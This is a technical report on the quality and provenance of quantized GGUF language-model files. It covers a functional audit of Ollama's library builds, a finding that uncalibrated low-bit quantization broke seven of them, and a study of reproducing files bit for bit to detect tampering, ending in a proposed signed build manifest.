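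Without a signature, a downloader has to rely on the account name to identify IBM's files. The text of the model card isn't enough, because the card for *granite-4.1-3b-GGUF* from Dzluck, a community account, has nearly the same wording as IBM's. Dzluck may have innocently copied the wording along with IBM's pipeline, which IBM invites people to copy and use for test builds under their own accounts. IBM has also had to clear up confusion about where its official files are. In the 2025 discussion, its representative said that IBM would start putting them in the ibm-granite account, alongside the original models.

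GitHub offers a stronger record than a run number in a message. GitHub's *Artifact attestations* describes how a workflow can produce a signed statement that links a file to the workflow, the repository, the exact version of the code and the event that started the run. GitHub says this takes only a few added lines and no management of secret keys. The statement gives greater assurance when a shared, reusable workflow produces it, and IBM's pipeline already uses reusable workflows for several steps. A downloader could use the statement to detect a file that someone had uploaded by hand with a made-up run number. IBM would also have to publish the file's test results to show how well it works.

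## The official Ollama library: 305 files put to a functional test

IBM tests its Granite files before release but publishes few of the results. Ollama documents no functional test for the registry builds in its official library. In August 2026 Patodiya ran one on 305 of these builds, and seven failed almost every programming task. Five of the seven contained exactly the weights that the standard tools produce from the developer's checkpoint, so checking how they were derived would have found nothing wrong.

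### The files and the tasks

Ollama calls each downloadable version of a model a tag. For example, `qwen2.5-coder:3b-instruct-q2_K` is a programming model from Alibaba with about three billion parameters, stored in llama.cpp's roughly 2-bit format. Its Ollama page shows 15.7 million downloads, apparently the total for all versions of Qwen2.5-Coder.

Patodiya chose 15 model lines, eight for programming and seven general. The audit covered every tag in those lines whose model follows instructions and can write code, whose name includes a quantization level, and whose file is no larger than 8 GB. This gave 305 files from 35 model variants, mostly different sizes of the same models. Fourteen of the files hold 16-bit weights and the rest are quantized. Patodiya also tested 22 community uploads from 12 popular Hugging Face repositories, quantized at levels from Q2_K to Q4_K_M.

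The tasks came from HumanEval+, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems with automatic tests for each answer. Running the whole benchmark on every file would have taken a long time, so Patodiya built a 15-task screen using results from 24 versions of Qwen2.5-Coder that had already been through the full benchmark. One version was broken. The other 23 had all solved 39 problems in common, and Patodiya used the first 15 of these, which any working file should solve easily. If the 15 problems had been chosen at random, at least one of the 23 working versions would have missed the pass mark 94 per cent of the time.

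That pass mark is nine tasks out of 15. A low score may only mean that the model itself is weak, so Patodiya compared each file with a baseline, the median score of the same model's versions at 6 bits or more. A file that solved at most two tasks became a suspect if its baseline was eight or higher. Patodiya then ran each suspect on all 164 problems and called it non-functional if it solved 16 or fewer (under 10 per cent).

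Every file ran in the same version of Ollama with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. A second machine reproduced 225 answers byte for byte. In the first scoring, every file failed one problem whose tests were slow and could exceed the time limit when several evaluations ran at once. Patodiya therefore rescored the failed answers one at a time. The number of files below the pass mark fell from 50 to 39, but the same seven files remained suspect.

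### The seven failures

| Model | Level | Tasks solved, of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | q2_K, q3_K_S, q3_K_M and q3_K_L | 0 at every level |
| Phi-3.5 mini (3.8B) | q2_K | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q2_K | 0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | q3_K_S | 6 |

The seven files make up 2.3 per cent of the 305. Versions of one model tend to fail together, so Patodiya considers the share of model variants a better summary. That share is three in 35, or 8.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.0 to 22.4 per cent.

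All seven failures are among the 48 files that quantize a model of at most four billion parameters to 2 or 3 bits. None of the other 257 files was suspect. *Saying, Not Knowing* (Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak, 2026) reports that Ollama's default download for Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B is Q4_K_M, a 4-bit level. People who accept the default are therefore less exposed to these failures than those who pick the smallest file.

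Comparison with a baseline cannot identify a model that does badly at every precision. All 12 DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B files, which lack the pre-tokenizer entry, solved between one and six of the 15 screening tasks, and even the 16-bit version solved 16 of 164. Patodiya found eight files beyond the seven already counted that solved 16 or fewer, and seven of these eight were DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B files. At least seven files are therefore nearly useless, and the true number may be higher.

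A user could easily miss some of these faults, because the files load without an error and produce text at normal speed. Patodiya tested each file by asking for a function that returns the length of a string. The q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B produced a stream of unrelated words. The q3_K_M version wrote a fluent introduction, the function's first line and a description of what it does, then stopped before writing the function's body.

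Singh and colleagues found similar failures with a different test. They asked 27 quantized models to use 429 rare English words in sentences and to define them. Ollama's q2_K builds of Phi-3, Phi-3.5 and the general-purpose Qwen2.5 3B lost more than 97 per cent of their full-precision scores on both tasks. Singh and colleagues could not tell from the scores alone whether the quantization had gone wrong or whether these models could not work after so much compression.

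### Rebuilding the files from source

Patodiya addressed that question by rebuilding five of the seven failing files. The original Llama 3.2 weights are behind a licence agreement, and Patodiya did not rebuild the two files made from them, so the cause of their failure remains open. For the other five, the procedure was as follows:

1. Look in the failing file's metadata for signs of an importance matrix. There were none, which suggested plain, uncalibrated quantization.
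2. Download a fixed revision of the developer's checkpoint and convert it to a 16-bit GGUF file with llama.cpp.
3. Quantize that file to the same level without an importance matrix.
4. Compare the two files tensor by tensor, checking number format, dimensions and bytes. Differences in metadata and in the order of the tensors do not count.
5. Run both files on the same tasks.

If the rebuild had worked and Ollama's file had not, Patodiya would have judged the file defective. Patodiya decided before starting that this verdict required the rebuild to solve at least five of the 15 tasks and at least four more than Ollama's file.

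None of the five files met it. The four Qwen files matched their rebuilds in all 434 tensors and gave identical answers on all 15 tasks. The Phi-3.5 file matched its rebuild in all 197 tensors after one adjustment. Current llama.cpp stores 32 of that model's attention tensors at 3 bits, whereas Ollama's file has them at 2 bits, so Patodiya set them to 2 bits in the rebuild. This rebuild also solved none of the 164 problems.

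The conversion process was sound, since Patodiya used it to make a Q4_K_M version of the same 16-bit Qwen file that solved 129 of the 164 problems. The five files failed on both Nvidia and Apple graphics chips, so the runtime was not the cause either.

The five files therefore fail the functional test even though their tensors match what Ollama's apparent recipe produces from the developer's weights, with no corruption or tampering. Someone who had only compared them with a rebuild would have approved all five. This comparison leaves out the metadata, so it is less strict than the bit-for-bit test that Liu and Tsai applied to popular files on Hugging Face.

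### What calibration changed

Patodiya next rebuilt the files with an importance matrix, keeping the weights, the software and each tensor's number format the same. The table shows how many of the 164 problems each version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B solved. The ranges in the third column cover two matrices, one calculated from Wikipedia text and the other from Python code.

| Level | Ollama's file | Rebuild with an imatrix | bartowski's file | Qwen's own file |
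|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2_K | 0 | 106–113 | 104 | 102 |
| Q3_K_M | 0 | 76–89 | 81 | 125 |
| Q3_K_L | 0 | 80–86 | 77 | not available |

Ollama's 4-bit version of the model solved 132, so calibration recovered much of the lost ability at these three levels. It helped less at the fourth failing level, Q3_K_S, where no calibrated version solved more than 30. The calibrated Q2_K file did better than the larger 3-bit files, and Patodiya has not found out why.

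For Phi-3.5, moving the 32 attention tensors to 3 bits raised the score from 0 to 21, and adding an importance matrix raised it to 37. Ollama's 4-bit version solves 74.

These figures measure the full effect of supplying a matrix, which also makes llama.cpp use a different method to search for the scales in these formats. The text used to make the matrix mattered less than having one, although Qwen solved 6 to 13 more problems at each level with the Python matrix than with the Wikipedia matrix. The choice of text seems to matter less as precision rises. Bartowski reports in *New imatrix dataset* that it has little predictable effect above roughly 4 bits per weight.

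The recipe alone was not enough to predict the failures. Ollama's low-bit files of the smaller Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B also match uncalibrated rebuilds tensor for tensor, yet they solve 13 to 15 of the 15 screening tasks. On 49 other problems, however, the 1.5B model's q2_K version solved 10 and its 4-bit version solved 28, so a high screening score does not mean that a low-bit file is as good as a larger one.

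The quantization level in a file's name can also be misleading. The 2-bit and 3-bit formats need blocks of 256 weights, but the rows of Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B have 896 weights, which isn't a multiple of 256. The quantizer falls back to 4-bit formats for many tensors, so files labelled as 2-bit or 3-bit use 5.4 to 5.9 bits per weight.

Even two files with the same format throughout can differ in quality. *GSQ* (2026) presents a method for improving quantized weights that can start from an existing file and choose better codes for it. This raised the average score of an Unsloth Q2_K file of Qwen3 8B over three benchmarks from 50.0 to 56.3 without changing the format.

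llama.cpp offers publishers only partial protection. It refuses to make its very lowest-bit formats without an importance matrix, but its authors deliberately exempted Q2_K and the Q3_K family, the levels at which all seven files failed.

### The mistaken first diagnosis

In the first version of the study, Patodiya instead called the Qwen and Phi files defective conversions, because bartowski's files of the same models at the same quantization levels worked. But bartowski had used an importance matrix and Ollama had not, so the difference could have come from that rather than from a bad conversion.

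Patodiya had reported the broken Qwen files in a public issue on Ollama's GitHub page. GitHub user mitoyosh reproduced a failure on other hardware and suggested that missing calibration might be the cause. The uncalibrated rebuilds then served as a test of that idea, and the results overturned the original verdict.

The first comparison of the tensors also went wrong. Patodiya's script hashed them in the order they appeared in each file, so it reported every rebuild as different from Ollama's version. Once the script ignored the order, the files matched.

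A further risk of comparing against another publisher's file is that it may be the same file. Ollama's broken Phi-3.5 build is byte-identical to two uploads on Hugging Face under unrelated names. A third upload has the same tensors but a different file hash, so only comparing the tensors shows that it is a copy. Someone who tested all four might mistake their shared failure for independent evidence that the model cannot work at 2 bits.

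### Cheaper warning signs

Running model-written code takes some care, so a hub might prefer a check that avoids it. Patodiya tried two simple statistics. Truncation is the share of answers that reach the length limit, and repetition is the share of an answer made up of its most frequent six-word sequence. Flagging files when either statistic reaches 0.3 catches four of the seven failures, but it also flags six other files, four of which are weak DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B builds.

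The rule misses the q3_K_M and q3_K_L versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and the q3_K_S version of Llama 3.2 1B. Their answers end before the limit and contain little repetition.

Perplexity, the measure of prediction that llama.cpp's CI uses, did better. For Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, it rose as the number of solved problems fell:

| Version of Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | Perplexity relative to 16-bit | Tasks solved, of 164 |
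|---|---|---|
| Ollama's Q4_K_M | 1.05 times | 132 |
| Q2_K with an imatrix | about 1.3 times | 106–113 |
| Q3_K_M with an imatrix | about 6 times | 76–89 |
| Ollama's Q3_K_M | about 29 times | 0 |
| Ollama's Q2_K | about 5,700 times | 0 |

A limit anywhere from 10 to 25 times the 16-bit perplexity would have caught all five failures that Patodiya measured. But Patodiya chose that range after seeing the results. Patodiya also did not measure the Llama 3.2 files or most of the healthy ones, so the rate of false alarms is unknown.

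The relationship between perplexity and problems solved also varies between models. An uncalibrated Phi-3.5 rebuild with llama.cpp's current mix of formats has a perplexity of 12.3, less than twice the 16-bit figure, but solves only 21 problems. The calibrated Q3_K_M version of Qwen2.5-Coder has a perplexity above 70 but solves at least 76. A fixed perplexity limit of 20, like the one in llama.cpp's CI, would accept the Phi-3.5 file and reject the Qwen2.5-Coder file.

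Singh and colleagues found the same weakness in their vocabulary tests. At Q2_K, perplexity rose by 44.7 per cent for Qwen2.5 7B and by 47.6 per cent for IBM's Granite 4.0 H 1B, in a build by Unsloth. The Qwen model lost 3.6 per cent of its correct definitions, while the Granite model lost 43.6 per cent. When prompted to define "dirge", the Granite file output that it was not a recognised English word, yet it used the word fluently in sentences. Perplexity can show that a file has collapsed, but a file with acceptable perplexity may still have lost an ability its users need.

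### A test before publication

Patodiya proposes that registries put each file through a gate before they publish it:

1. If a 16-bit version exists, compare the perplexities and flag a file whose figure is many times higher.
2. Run the 15-task screen. Publish the file if it solves at least nine tasks and has no perplexity flag.
3. Give a flagged file that is not a suspect the full benchmark, and publish it only if it solves 17 of the 164 problems. The run can stop at the seventeenth.
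4. Rebuild a suspect from source without calibration and compare the tensors. Then make a calibrated version and put that through the gate. If it also fails, withhold that level.

The publisher would record the recipe and any calibration text in the file's metadata.

The screen takes between 12 and 105 seconds of generation per file on a consumer graphics card, with a median of 30 seconds, plus download time. At that median, generation for all 305 files would take about two and a half hours. A rebuild takes more work, but only seven files in the audit would have needed one.

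To find out how many non-functional files the screen misses, Patodiya tested 66 of the files that had passed it on a different set of 49 problems, with further runs where needed, and found none. On the most cautious calculation, up to 22 of the 223 files from which the random part of the sample was drawn could still be non-functional.

The gate tests only for near-total failure. A file that solves 17 problems out of 164 can pass the third step, and the much-weakened q2_K version of Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B passes at the second. The gate covers only Python programming, so a file like the Granite build that lost its rare words might pass. Patodiya tuned the 15 tasks on Qwen2.5-Coder, the family that produced four of the seven failures, so the tasks may suit other models less well.

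The evidence comes from one registry, one version of the runtime and files of at most 8 GB. Most of the evidence on calibration comes from a single model. Patodiya settled the exact rule for calling a file "rescued" after the first rebuilds, but this is less worrying because a change from 0 to more than 100 solved problems would satisfy any sensible rule.

Even with these limits, the case for screening low-bit files is strong. A 30-second test would have caught all five rebuilt files, which Ollama was still serving unchanged in October 2026 without a warning on its library pages.

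### Official builds and community files

At the levels where Ollama's files failed, calibrated community uploads did far better. bartowski's three Qwen files in the table solved between 77 and 104 problems, and bartowski's Phi-3.5 file solved 34, while Ollama's versions solved none. The Qwen team's own files did about as well as bartowski's at Q2_K and clearly better at Q3_K_M. Their metadata labels them as made with AWQ, another calibration method, but they also contain an extra tensor, so calibration may not explain the whole difference. The team offers only two of Ollama's four low-bit levels.

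The advantage came from calibration, and community uploaders do not always calibrate. The three copies of the broken Phi-3.5 weights on Hugging Face are also community uploads. Calibration does not always help, either. One of Unsloth's two calibrated files of Llama 3.2 1B solved one of the 15 screening tasks, and the other solved four.

Ollama's files did better on chat templates than the community files. Only two of the 22 community files in Patodiya's audit failed. Both were DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B files uploaded by TheBloke, and their only fault was a missing template. In 28 of their 30 screening answers, the model invented further turns of the conversation. Ollama's builds of the same model solved 14 of the 15 tasks at both levels.

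Files of larger models probably differ less between publishers, but community files can still be better. localbench's *Gemma 4 31B GGUF Quality Benchmark* compared files from Unsloth, bartowski, lmstudio-community and ggml-org by how far their next-token probabilities differed from those of the 16-bit model. The best files for their size came from Unsloth and bartowski, though neither was best at every size.

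Community uploaders may also disclose more than Ollama does. On Ollama's hub, a user called mannix offers a 2-bit version of the same Qwen model, *qwen2.5-coder:3b-iq2_xxs*, and names the calibration text on the download page. Ollama's official pages for the failing builds give no recipe. Patodiya did not test mannix's file, so its quality is unknown, but users can at least see that someone calibrated it.

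## Rebuilding popular GGUF files bit for bit

Patodiya could match five of Ollama's broken files tensor for tensor partly because Ollama had quantized them without an importance matrix and with mostly standard settings. Many popular community files are made using calibration and a customised recipe, so an outsider needs more information to rebuild them. Liu and Tsai measured how often publishers supply that information, then tried to rebuild several files for which it was nearly complete.

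Re-derivation means rebuilding a file from its stated inputs and comparing the result bit for bit. It tests whether the file was faithfully derived from those inputs, but not whether it works, as Patodiya's five files showed.

### Reproducible builds in ordinary software

Most people install programs that someone else compiled. Even if the source code is public and harmless, the person who compiled it could have added malicious code, and so could an intruder on that person's computer. Reproducible builds address this risk by making compilation repeatable, so that anyone can compile the same source and check that the result is identical to the distributed program.

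The Linux distribution Debian tests for this continuously by building each package twice under different conditions. More than 96 per cent of the packages in its "bookworm" release for ordinary PCs come out identical. Many of the remaining differences have trivial causes that can be removed, such as timestamps, folder names or file order. Developers either stop the rest of the build environment from affecting the output or record it so that others can recreate it.

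llama.cpp is one of the programs that Debian tests. Reinholdtsen (2026), in *Bug#1113813*, pointed to a remaining difference in the manual page of its benchmarking tool. A year earlier llama.cpp had accepted a more important repair from a developer working on reproducible builds for openSUSE, another Linux distribution. The compiler option `-march=native` uses whatever instructions the build machine's processor offers, so different machines produced different programs. As bmwiedemann (2025), in *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted*, explained, this made results difficult to verify. llama.cpp now avoids the option when someone asks for a reproducible build.

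These efforts cover the program that makes and loads GGUF files. The files themselves need a separate test, because the program's output also depends on everything the publisher feeds into it.

### The Independent Verifiability Rate

In Liu and Tsai's quantization formula, given earlier, *W* is the source weights and *Q* is the finished file. They take *W* to be the full-precision GGUF file that the publisher quantized, so their main test begins after the conversion from the developer's checkpoint.

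A file counts as verifiable if an outsider who has only the disclosed inputs can produce a file with the same hash. The Independent Verifiability Rate, or IVR, is the share of files that meet this condition:

IVR = (files that an outsider can re-derive bit for bit) / (files evaluated)

The rebuild rate depends on what publishers disclose. Even if a publisher can reproduce a file from private notes, the file fails the rebuild test until those notes are public.

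In August 2026, Liu and Tsai took the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face over the previous 30 days. Two contained no GGUF weights, which left 198. They picked one file from each, preferring Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, which is enough to read the metadata. They also searched all 198 model cards for version numbers and build details.

| What the publisher makes available | Repositories, of 198 |
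|---|---|
| Source weights and any imatrix, counting weights in the declared base model's repository | 148 |
| Source weights and any imatrix, counting only a full-precision GGUF in the same repository | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The compiler, processor type or floating-point setting of the build | 0 |
| Everything that the test requires | 0 |

The IVR was therefore 0 out of 198. It was still zero when Liu and Tsai counted only the 165 text and multimodal language models, leaving out speech, image and other specialised models.

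The figure of 148 is probably too high. If someone has fine-tuned a model (trained it further), the declared base model may be the version before that training, which is the wrong source for a rebuild. Publishers can also tell the quantizer to leave out any record of an imatrix, and Liu and Tsai would have counted such a file as uncalibrated.

Of the 19 cards that list a llama.cpp release, 18 came from two publishers whose standard template includes it. Another 60 cards mention hardware, such as Apple's chips, but only for running the model. One card gives some of the build options. Liu and Tsai also had AI agents try to disprove the verdict "not verifiable" for 12 cards, and none succeeded.

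### Why zero does not mean irreproducible

GGUF has no standard field for the quantizer's release or for any part of the build environment. The field `general.quantization_version` holds the revision of the number formats, not the quantizer's release. A file could have passed only if its publisher had written the missing details on the model card, so the zero partly reflects the design of the format.

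Of the 198 files, 44 failed Liu and Tsai's test because they had no record of the environment, although Liu and Tsai had not established that the environment matters for these files. The 44 include 23 files in the simpler Q8_0 and Q4_0 formats.

An outsider without the record can also guess, by rebuilding the file in several likely environments and accepting it if one result matches. Liu and Tsai's trial shows that this works for at least three of the 198 sampled files. They did not measure how many more an outsider could match with more attempts.

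If an outsider guesses the build environment and the rebuilt file does not match the published one, they cannot tell whether someone altered the published file or the guesses were wrong. With a full record of the environment, a mismatch would point to a problem with the published file.

### What the model card leaves out

The trial used four of the 198 repositories, all from bartowski, who discloses more than most publishers. One holds Qwen2.5 7B, quantized with llama.cpp b3772, and the other three hold different sizes of Qwen3.5, quantized with b9222. Each repository includes a full-precision GGUF file, the imatrix, and Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions, and bartowski lists the llama.cpp release on the model card.

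Liu and Tsai first used only this information and the standard recipe for each label, then tried again with the exact number format of every tensor in bartowski's file. Like Patodiya, they compared the hash of each tensor and left out the metadata, because the quantizer writes the imatrix's location on the local disk into the metadata. Otherwise, two honest rebuilds on different computers could fail to match because of a folder name.

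The table gives the number of matching tensors. x86 is the processor type in most PCs, and arm64 is the type in recent Macs. Contraction, a compiler setting for floating-point arithmetic, is already off in the default x86 builds of b9222.

| File | Tensors | Card alone, x86 | With recipe, x86 | With recipe, arm64 default | With recipe, arm64 contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
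| Qwen3.5 2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 193 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5 4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 252 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | 170 | 141 | 141 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5 4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 | 339 |

With the card alone, only the Q8_0 file of Qwen2.5 7B matched completely. With the recipe and the right contraction setting, seven of the eight files matched on x86 and five on arm64.

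The recipe was missing because a label such as Q4_K_M does not fully describe bartowski's Qwen3.5 files. Qwen3.5 models combine ordinary attention layers with state-space layers, which carry a running summary of the text. bartowski kept the state-space tensors at 32 bits and stored some others at 5, 6 or 8 bits. In all, 75 to 100 tensors in each Q4_K_M file differ in format from the standard recipe.

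Liu and Tsai found the same pattern in all 23 quantized versions of Qwen3.5 0.8B. On x86, none matched from the label alone, but all did once they supplied the recipe. The pattern also appeared in bartowski's Q4_K_M version of Granite 4.2 3B, made with b10603. In that version, bartowski had given the attention tensors extra bits, and supplying the recipe raised the number of matches from 263 to all 363.

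Other publishers customise their recipes too. Unsloth advertises improved "layer selection" for its latest files and offers its imatrix for others to use. Anyone can recover a recipe from the table of tensors in the finished file. *Create optimized quants by using similar GGUFs as templates*, by spicyneuron, describes a quantization tool built around this idea.

The recipe sets only how many bits each tensor gets, so copying it from the file being tested does not weaken the check on that file's weights.

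### How a compiler setting changes the weights

Many processors can calculate *a* × *b* + *c* in one instruction, called a fused multiply-add, and round once at the end. Without this instruction, the processor rounds the product, adds *c*, and rounds again. In an optimization called contraction, the compiler replaces the two steps with the single instruction. This usually saves time and loses less precision, but it can change the last digit of the answer.

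When the quantizer searches for a block's scale, it uses sums of this kind to compare the candidates. In an invented example, a machine keeps three significant digits. The quantizer adds the squared error of the block's last weight to the total for the earlier weights, and switches to a new scale only if the new scale's total is lower.

| Candidate | Calculation | Total with two roundings | Total with one rounding |
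|---|---|---|---|
| Scale A | 1.20 × 1.20 + 0.180 | 1.62 | 1.62 |
| Scale B | 1.13 × 1.13 + 0.338 | 1.62 | 1.61 |

For scale B, the exact product is 1.2769. The two-step method rounds it to 1.28, adds 0.338 to get 1.618, and rounds that to 1.62. This is no better than scale A, so the quantizer keeps A. The fused method adds 0.338 to the unrounded product, gets 1.6149 and rounds to 1.61, so the quantizer switches to B.

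The new scale can then change the codes for the weights in the block, as in the earlier example of four weights. Real processors typically do these sums with about seven significant digits, so the choice changes only when two candidates are almost equal. But a large model has millions of blocks, and some will contain near-ties.

Liu and Tsai tested the effect by quantizing one file of Qwen2.5 1.5B on an Apple M4 and on an x86 Linux machine, with the same llama.cpp release and no imatrix. Each program gave the same bytes every time they ran it on the same machine. Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and the 4-bit format IQ4_XS came out different on the two machines. Only Q8_0, which does not search for a scale, matched. When they turned contraction off with the compiler option `-ffp-contract=off`, all four formats matched.

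The metadata was identical in both cases, so all the differences were in the weights. Removing timestamps and folder names, the usual remedy in ordinary software, would not have helped. The share of differing bytes grew with the size of the model in a comparison of the two settings on one machine at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The Q4_K_M file had a perplexity of 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with it on, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Liu and Tsai measured this for one model and one format.

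The problem also occurs outside language models. Developers at 3GPP, which sets standards for mobile phone networks, noticed that a codec no longer gave bit-exact output on recent Macs. 3GPP's *Compiler floating-point operation optimizations causing non-BE behaviour* traces the fault to version 14 of Apple's compiler, which turned contraction on by default. The developers proposed either using the same compiler option or building the program for x86.

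### The files that still did not match

On arm64, one tensor in each of two Q8_0 files did not match under any contraction setting. Some blocks in those tensors contain only zeros, so the quantizer divides zero by zero, and the two processor types round the result differently. The stored codes differ, but both versions give exactly the same weights because the scale is zero. A rebuilder would have to know the processor type, or llama.cpp would have to store such blocks in one standard way.

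The rebuild of the Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5 7B failed more seriously. llama.cpp b3772 compiles the quantization code with `-march=native`, so the output also depends on which instructions bartowski's machine supports. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and contraction setting, and the best matched 170 of 339 tensors. In a smaller pilot with Qwen2.5 1.5B and the same release, four honest rebuilds produced three different outputs, and none matched the published file.

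bartowski probably made both files honestly, but nobody can confirm that by rebuilding them without finding the original environment. The publisher could have prevented this with a short note at the time.

### Why the imatrix could not be recomputed

The successful rebuilds used bartowski's own imatrix. Liu and Tsai also tried to recreate the imatrix for Qwen3.5 0.8B from the same model, the calibration text linked on its card and the named llama.cpp release. The new imatrix had the same 186 entries with the same token counts, but none of the 186 sets of importance values was identical to the original.

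The median difference was only about 0.0055 per cent on both arm64 and x86. The two recomputed versions also differed slightly from each other. Turning contraction off did not change the arm64 result, so the cause was something else about how the machines add up the statistics. bartowski may have used a GPU, which can add numbers in a different order, but Liu and Tsai tested only CPUs.

Even these small differences affected the finished file. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own imatrix but kept the recipe and settings that had worked before, 141 of the 335 tensors came out different. A publisher who wants others to verify a calibrated file therefore has to release the exact imatrix, not just name the calibration text.

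The step from the developer's checkpoint to the full-precision GGUF was easier. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, Liu and Tsai converted a fixed revision of Qwen's checkpoint with the converter from the named release, and the result matched bartowski's file bit for bit. A newer converter produced the same tensors but different metadata. They tried this with only one repository, but the result suggests that an outsider could trace at least some files back to the weights the developer released.

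### What a signature on the finished file leaves open

A quantizer (here, the person or company that makes the file) could sign *Q* directly. The signature would show that whoever holds the key released those exact bytes, but it would be just as valid if the quantizer had secretly changed the weights.

Even if the developer signed the original weights *W* and the quantizer signed the quantized file *Q*, two valid signatures do not show that *Q* was made from *W*. The developer never saw *Q*, and the quantizer can sign any file. To check, someone has to repeat the quantization from *W* and compare the result with *Q*. Common signing schemes for models certify the files in a release and do not require this step.

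The comparison works best when the same inputs can produce only one correct file. Otherwise, a verifier who finds a mismatch has to decide whether it looks like tampering or ordinary variation between honest builds.

Liu and Tsai estimated how much tampering could pass as ordinary variation in the Q4_K weights of Qwen2.5 1.5B. Changing only the contraction setting altered 0.22 per cent of the weights, by a median of 0.014 standard deviations of the weights in the same tensor. Moving a 4-bit code by one step typically changes a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. A verifier could therefore count the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations and flag files with too many.

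It is difficult to set a limit on how many weights may move that far. Across five pairs of honest builds, between 0.018 and 0.19 per cent did. A verifier who does not know the publisher's environment has to tolerate 0.19 per cent to avoid accusing honest publishers. With that limit, Liu and Tsai caught every file in which they had changed at least 0.2 per cent of the weights at random. Smaller edits, of up to about two million weights (just under 0.2 per cent of the model's 1.1 billion Q4_K weights), could go unnoticed.

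The number falls to about 200,000 if the verifier knows which environments to compare but cannot recreate the publisher's build. If the verifier can recreate the build exactly, a single edit changes the hash.

A second statistic, the largest change to any single weight, detects a few large edits that the count would miss. The two statistics also detected the more damaging of several uniform changes to the block scales. Raising every main scale by 2 per cent ruined the model and was easy to detect, while raising them by 0.5 per cent went undetected but increased perplexity by only 0.29 per cent.

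However, random edits are a weak test of what a determined attacker could do. Liu and Tsai also showed that deliberately chosen edits could change a model's answer to a particular prompt without exceeding any of their statistical limits. They therefore use the statistics only to describe the problem and recommend exact re-derivation as the defence.

### Checking a random sample of blocks

A verifier could save work by rebuilding only some of the blocks. Suppose a file has *N* blocks, someone has altered *m* of them, and the verifier rebuilds *k* blocks chosen at random. *P* is the probability that the sample includes at least one altered block.

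The first block is intact with probability 1 − *m*/*N*. If it is intact, one fewer intact block remains, so the next block drawn is slightly less likely to be intact. The probability that all *k* blocks are intact is therefore at most (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*. Since 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*), this is at most e^(−*km*/*N*), and *P* is at least 1 − e^(−*km*/*N*).

For the upper limit, note that the sample contains *km*/*N* altered blocks on average. The probability of finding at least one cannot be greater than the average number found. Together, these steps give:

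1 − e^(−*km*/*N*) ≤ *P* ≤ *km*/*N*

A model with seven billion weights has about 2.7 × 10⁷ blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered 100 of them and the verifier wants a 95 per cent chance of catching it, the calculation is:

1. The chance of missing every altered block must be at most 5 per cent, so e^(−*km*/*N*) ≤ 0.05.
2. Taking logarithms gives *km*/*N* ≥ ln 20, which is about 3.
3. Therefore *k* ≥ 3 × (2.7 × 10⁷) / 100, or about 8.1 × 10⁵ blocks.

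That is 3 per cent of the file. The upper limit shows that a random sample needs at least about 2.6 × 10⁵ blocks to have a 95 per cent chance of detecting the alteration. If the attacker has altered only one block, the verifier needs to rebuild 95 per cent of the file to have the same chance.

A verifier who samples blocks also needs proof that each one belongs to the published file. The publisher could provide this with a Merkle tree, a hierarchy of hashes that ties every block to one hash at the top. Each proof would take about 800 bytes, so the proofs for 8.1 × 10⁵ blocks would total roughly 0.65 GB before removing duplicate hashes. The verifier also has to check the source weights, which means downloading all 14 GB if the developer has signed only one hash for the whole source. In that case, the verifier would do better to use the download for a full rebuild, which is certain to catch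 even a single altered block when there is only one correct output.

### A manifest that other people can check

Liu and Tsai propose that whoever quantizes a model should sign a manifest, a list of everything that went into the file. It would contain:

- a hash of the full-precision source weights
- the number format of every tensor
- a hash of the exact imatrix
- the quantizer program's release, build settings and processor type
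- the tokenizer, chat template and other non-weight parts

Independent rebuilders would repeat the quantization and publish signed reports of whether the result matched. The reports would go into an append-only public log, so nobody could quietly remove a report of a mismatch. Someone downloading the model could check the log without rebuilding anything. One honest and competent rebuilder would be enough to expose an altered file, if the listed settings allow only one output.

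Software developers already use similar records. For example, the Python package for spicyneuron's quantization tool has a signed attestation, much like those GitHub offers, with an entry in the Sigstore project's public log. The attestation covers the package but not the GGUF files people make with the tool.

Existing proposals for model records omit some of the information needed to rebuild a file. A draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, includes hashes of the source weights, the quantized file and the quantization tool. The tool's hash can confirm that someone has the right copy, but it can't be used to build an equivalent tool for a different type of computer. The draft also does not require the imatrix.

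The manifest would not show that the inputs are trustworthy. The quantizer usually supplies the full-precision GGUF, the imatrix and the chat template, and an exact rebuild would include any harmful content in them. A rebuild also would not reveal whether someone had prepared the source weights to misbehave after quantization. Files made with quantization methods that run on graphics chips, such as GPTQ and AWQ, may not be reproducible at all. For those, Liu and Tsai suggest special hardware that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which would require trusting the hardware.

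The successfully rebuilt files came from one publisher, and mostly from one model family, so other publishers' files may depend on details that did not come up in the trial. But under the proposal, a publisher who already releases the source weights and imatrix would only need to add a version number and a few build settings, since the table of formats is already in the file.

### Pull request 25353 and ggufpacker

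The simplest improvement is for llama.cpp to turn contraction off by default in its quantization code. The GitHub user theadamdanielsson proposed this in July 2026 in pull request 25353, with evidence that different compilers and processors were producing different files. Liu and Tsai confirmed in their experiments that the problem exists and that the fix works, and they recommend adopting it. The proposal was still open in September 2026.

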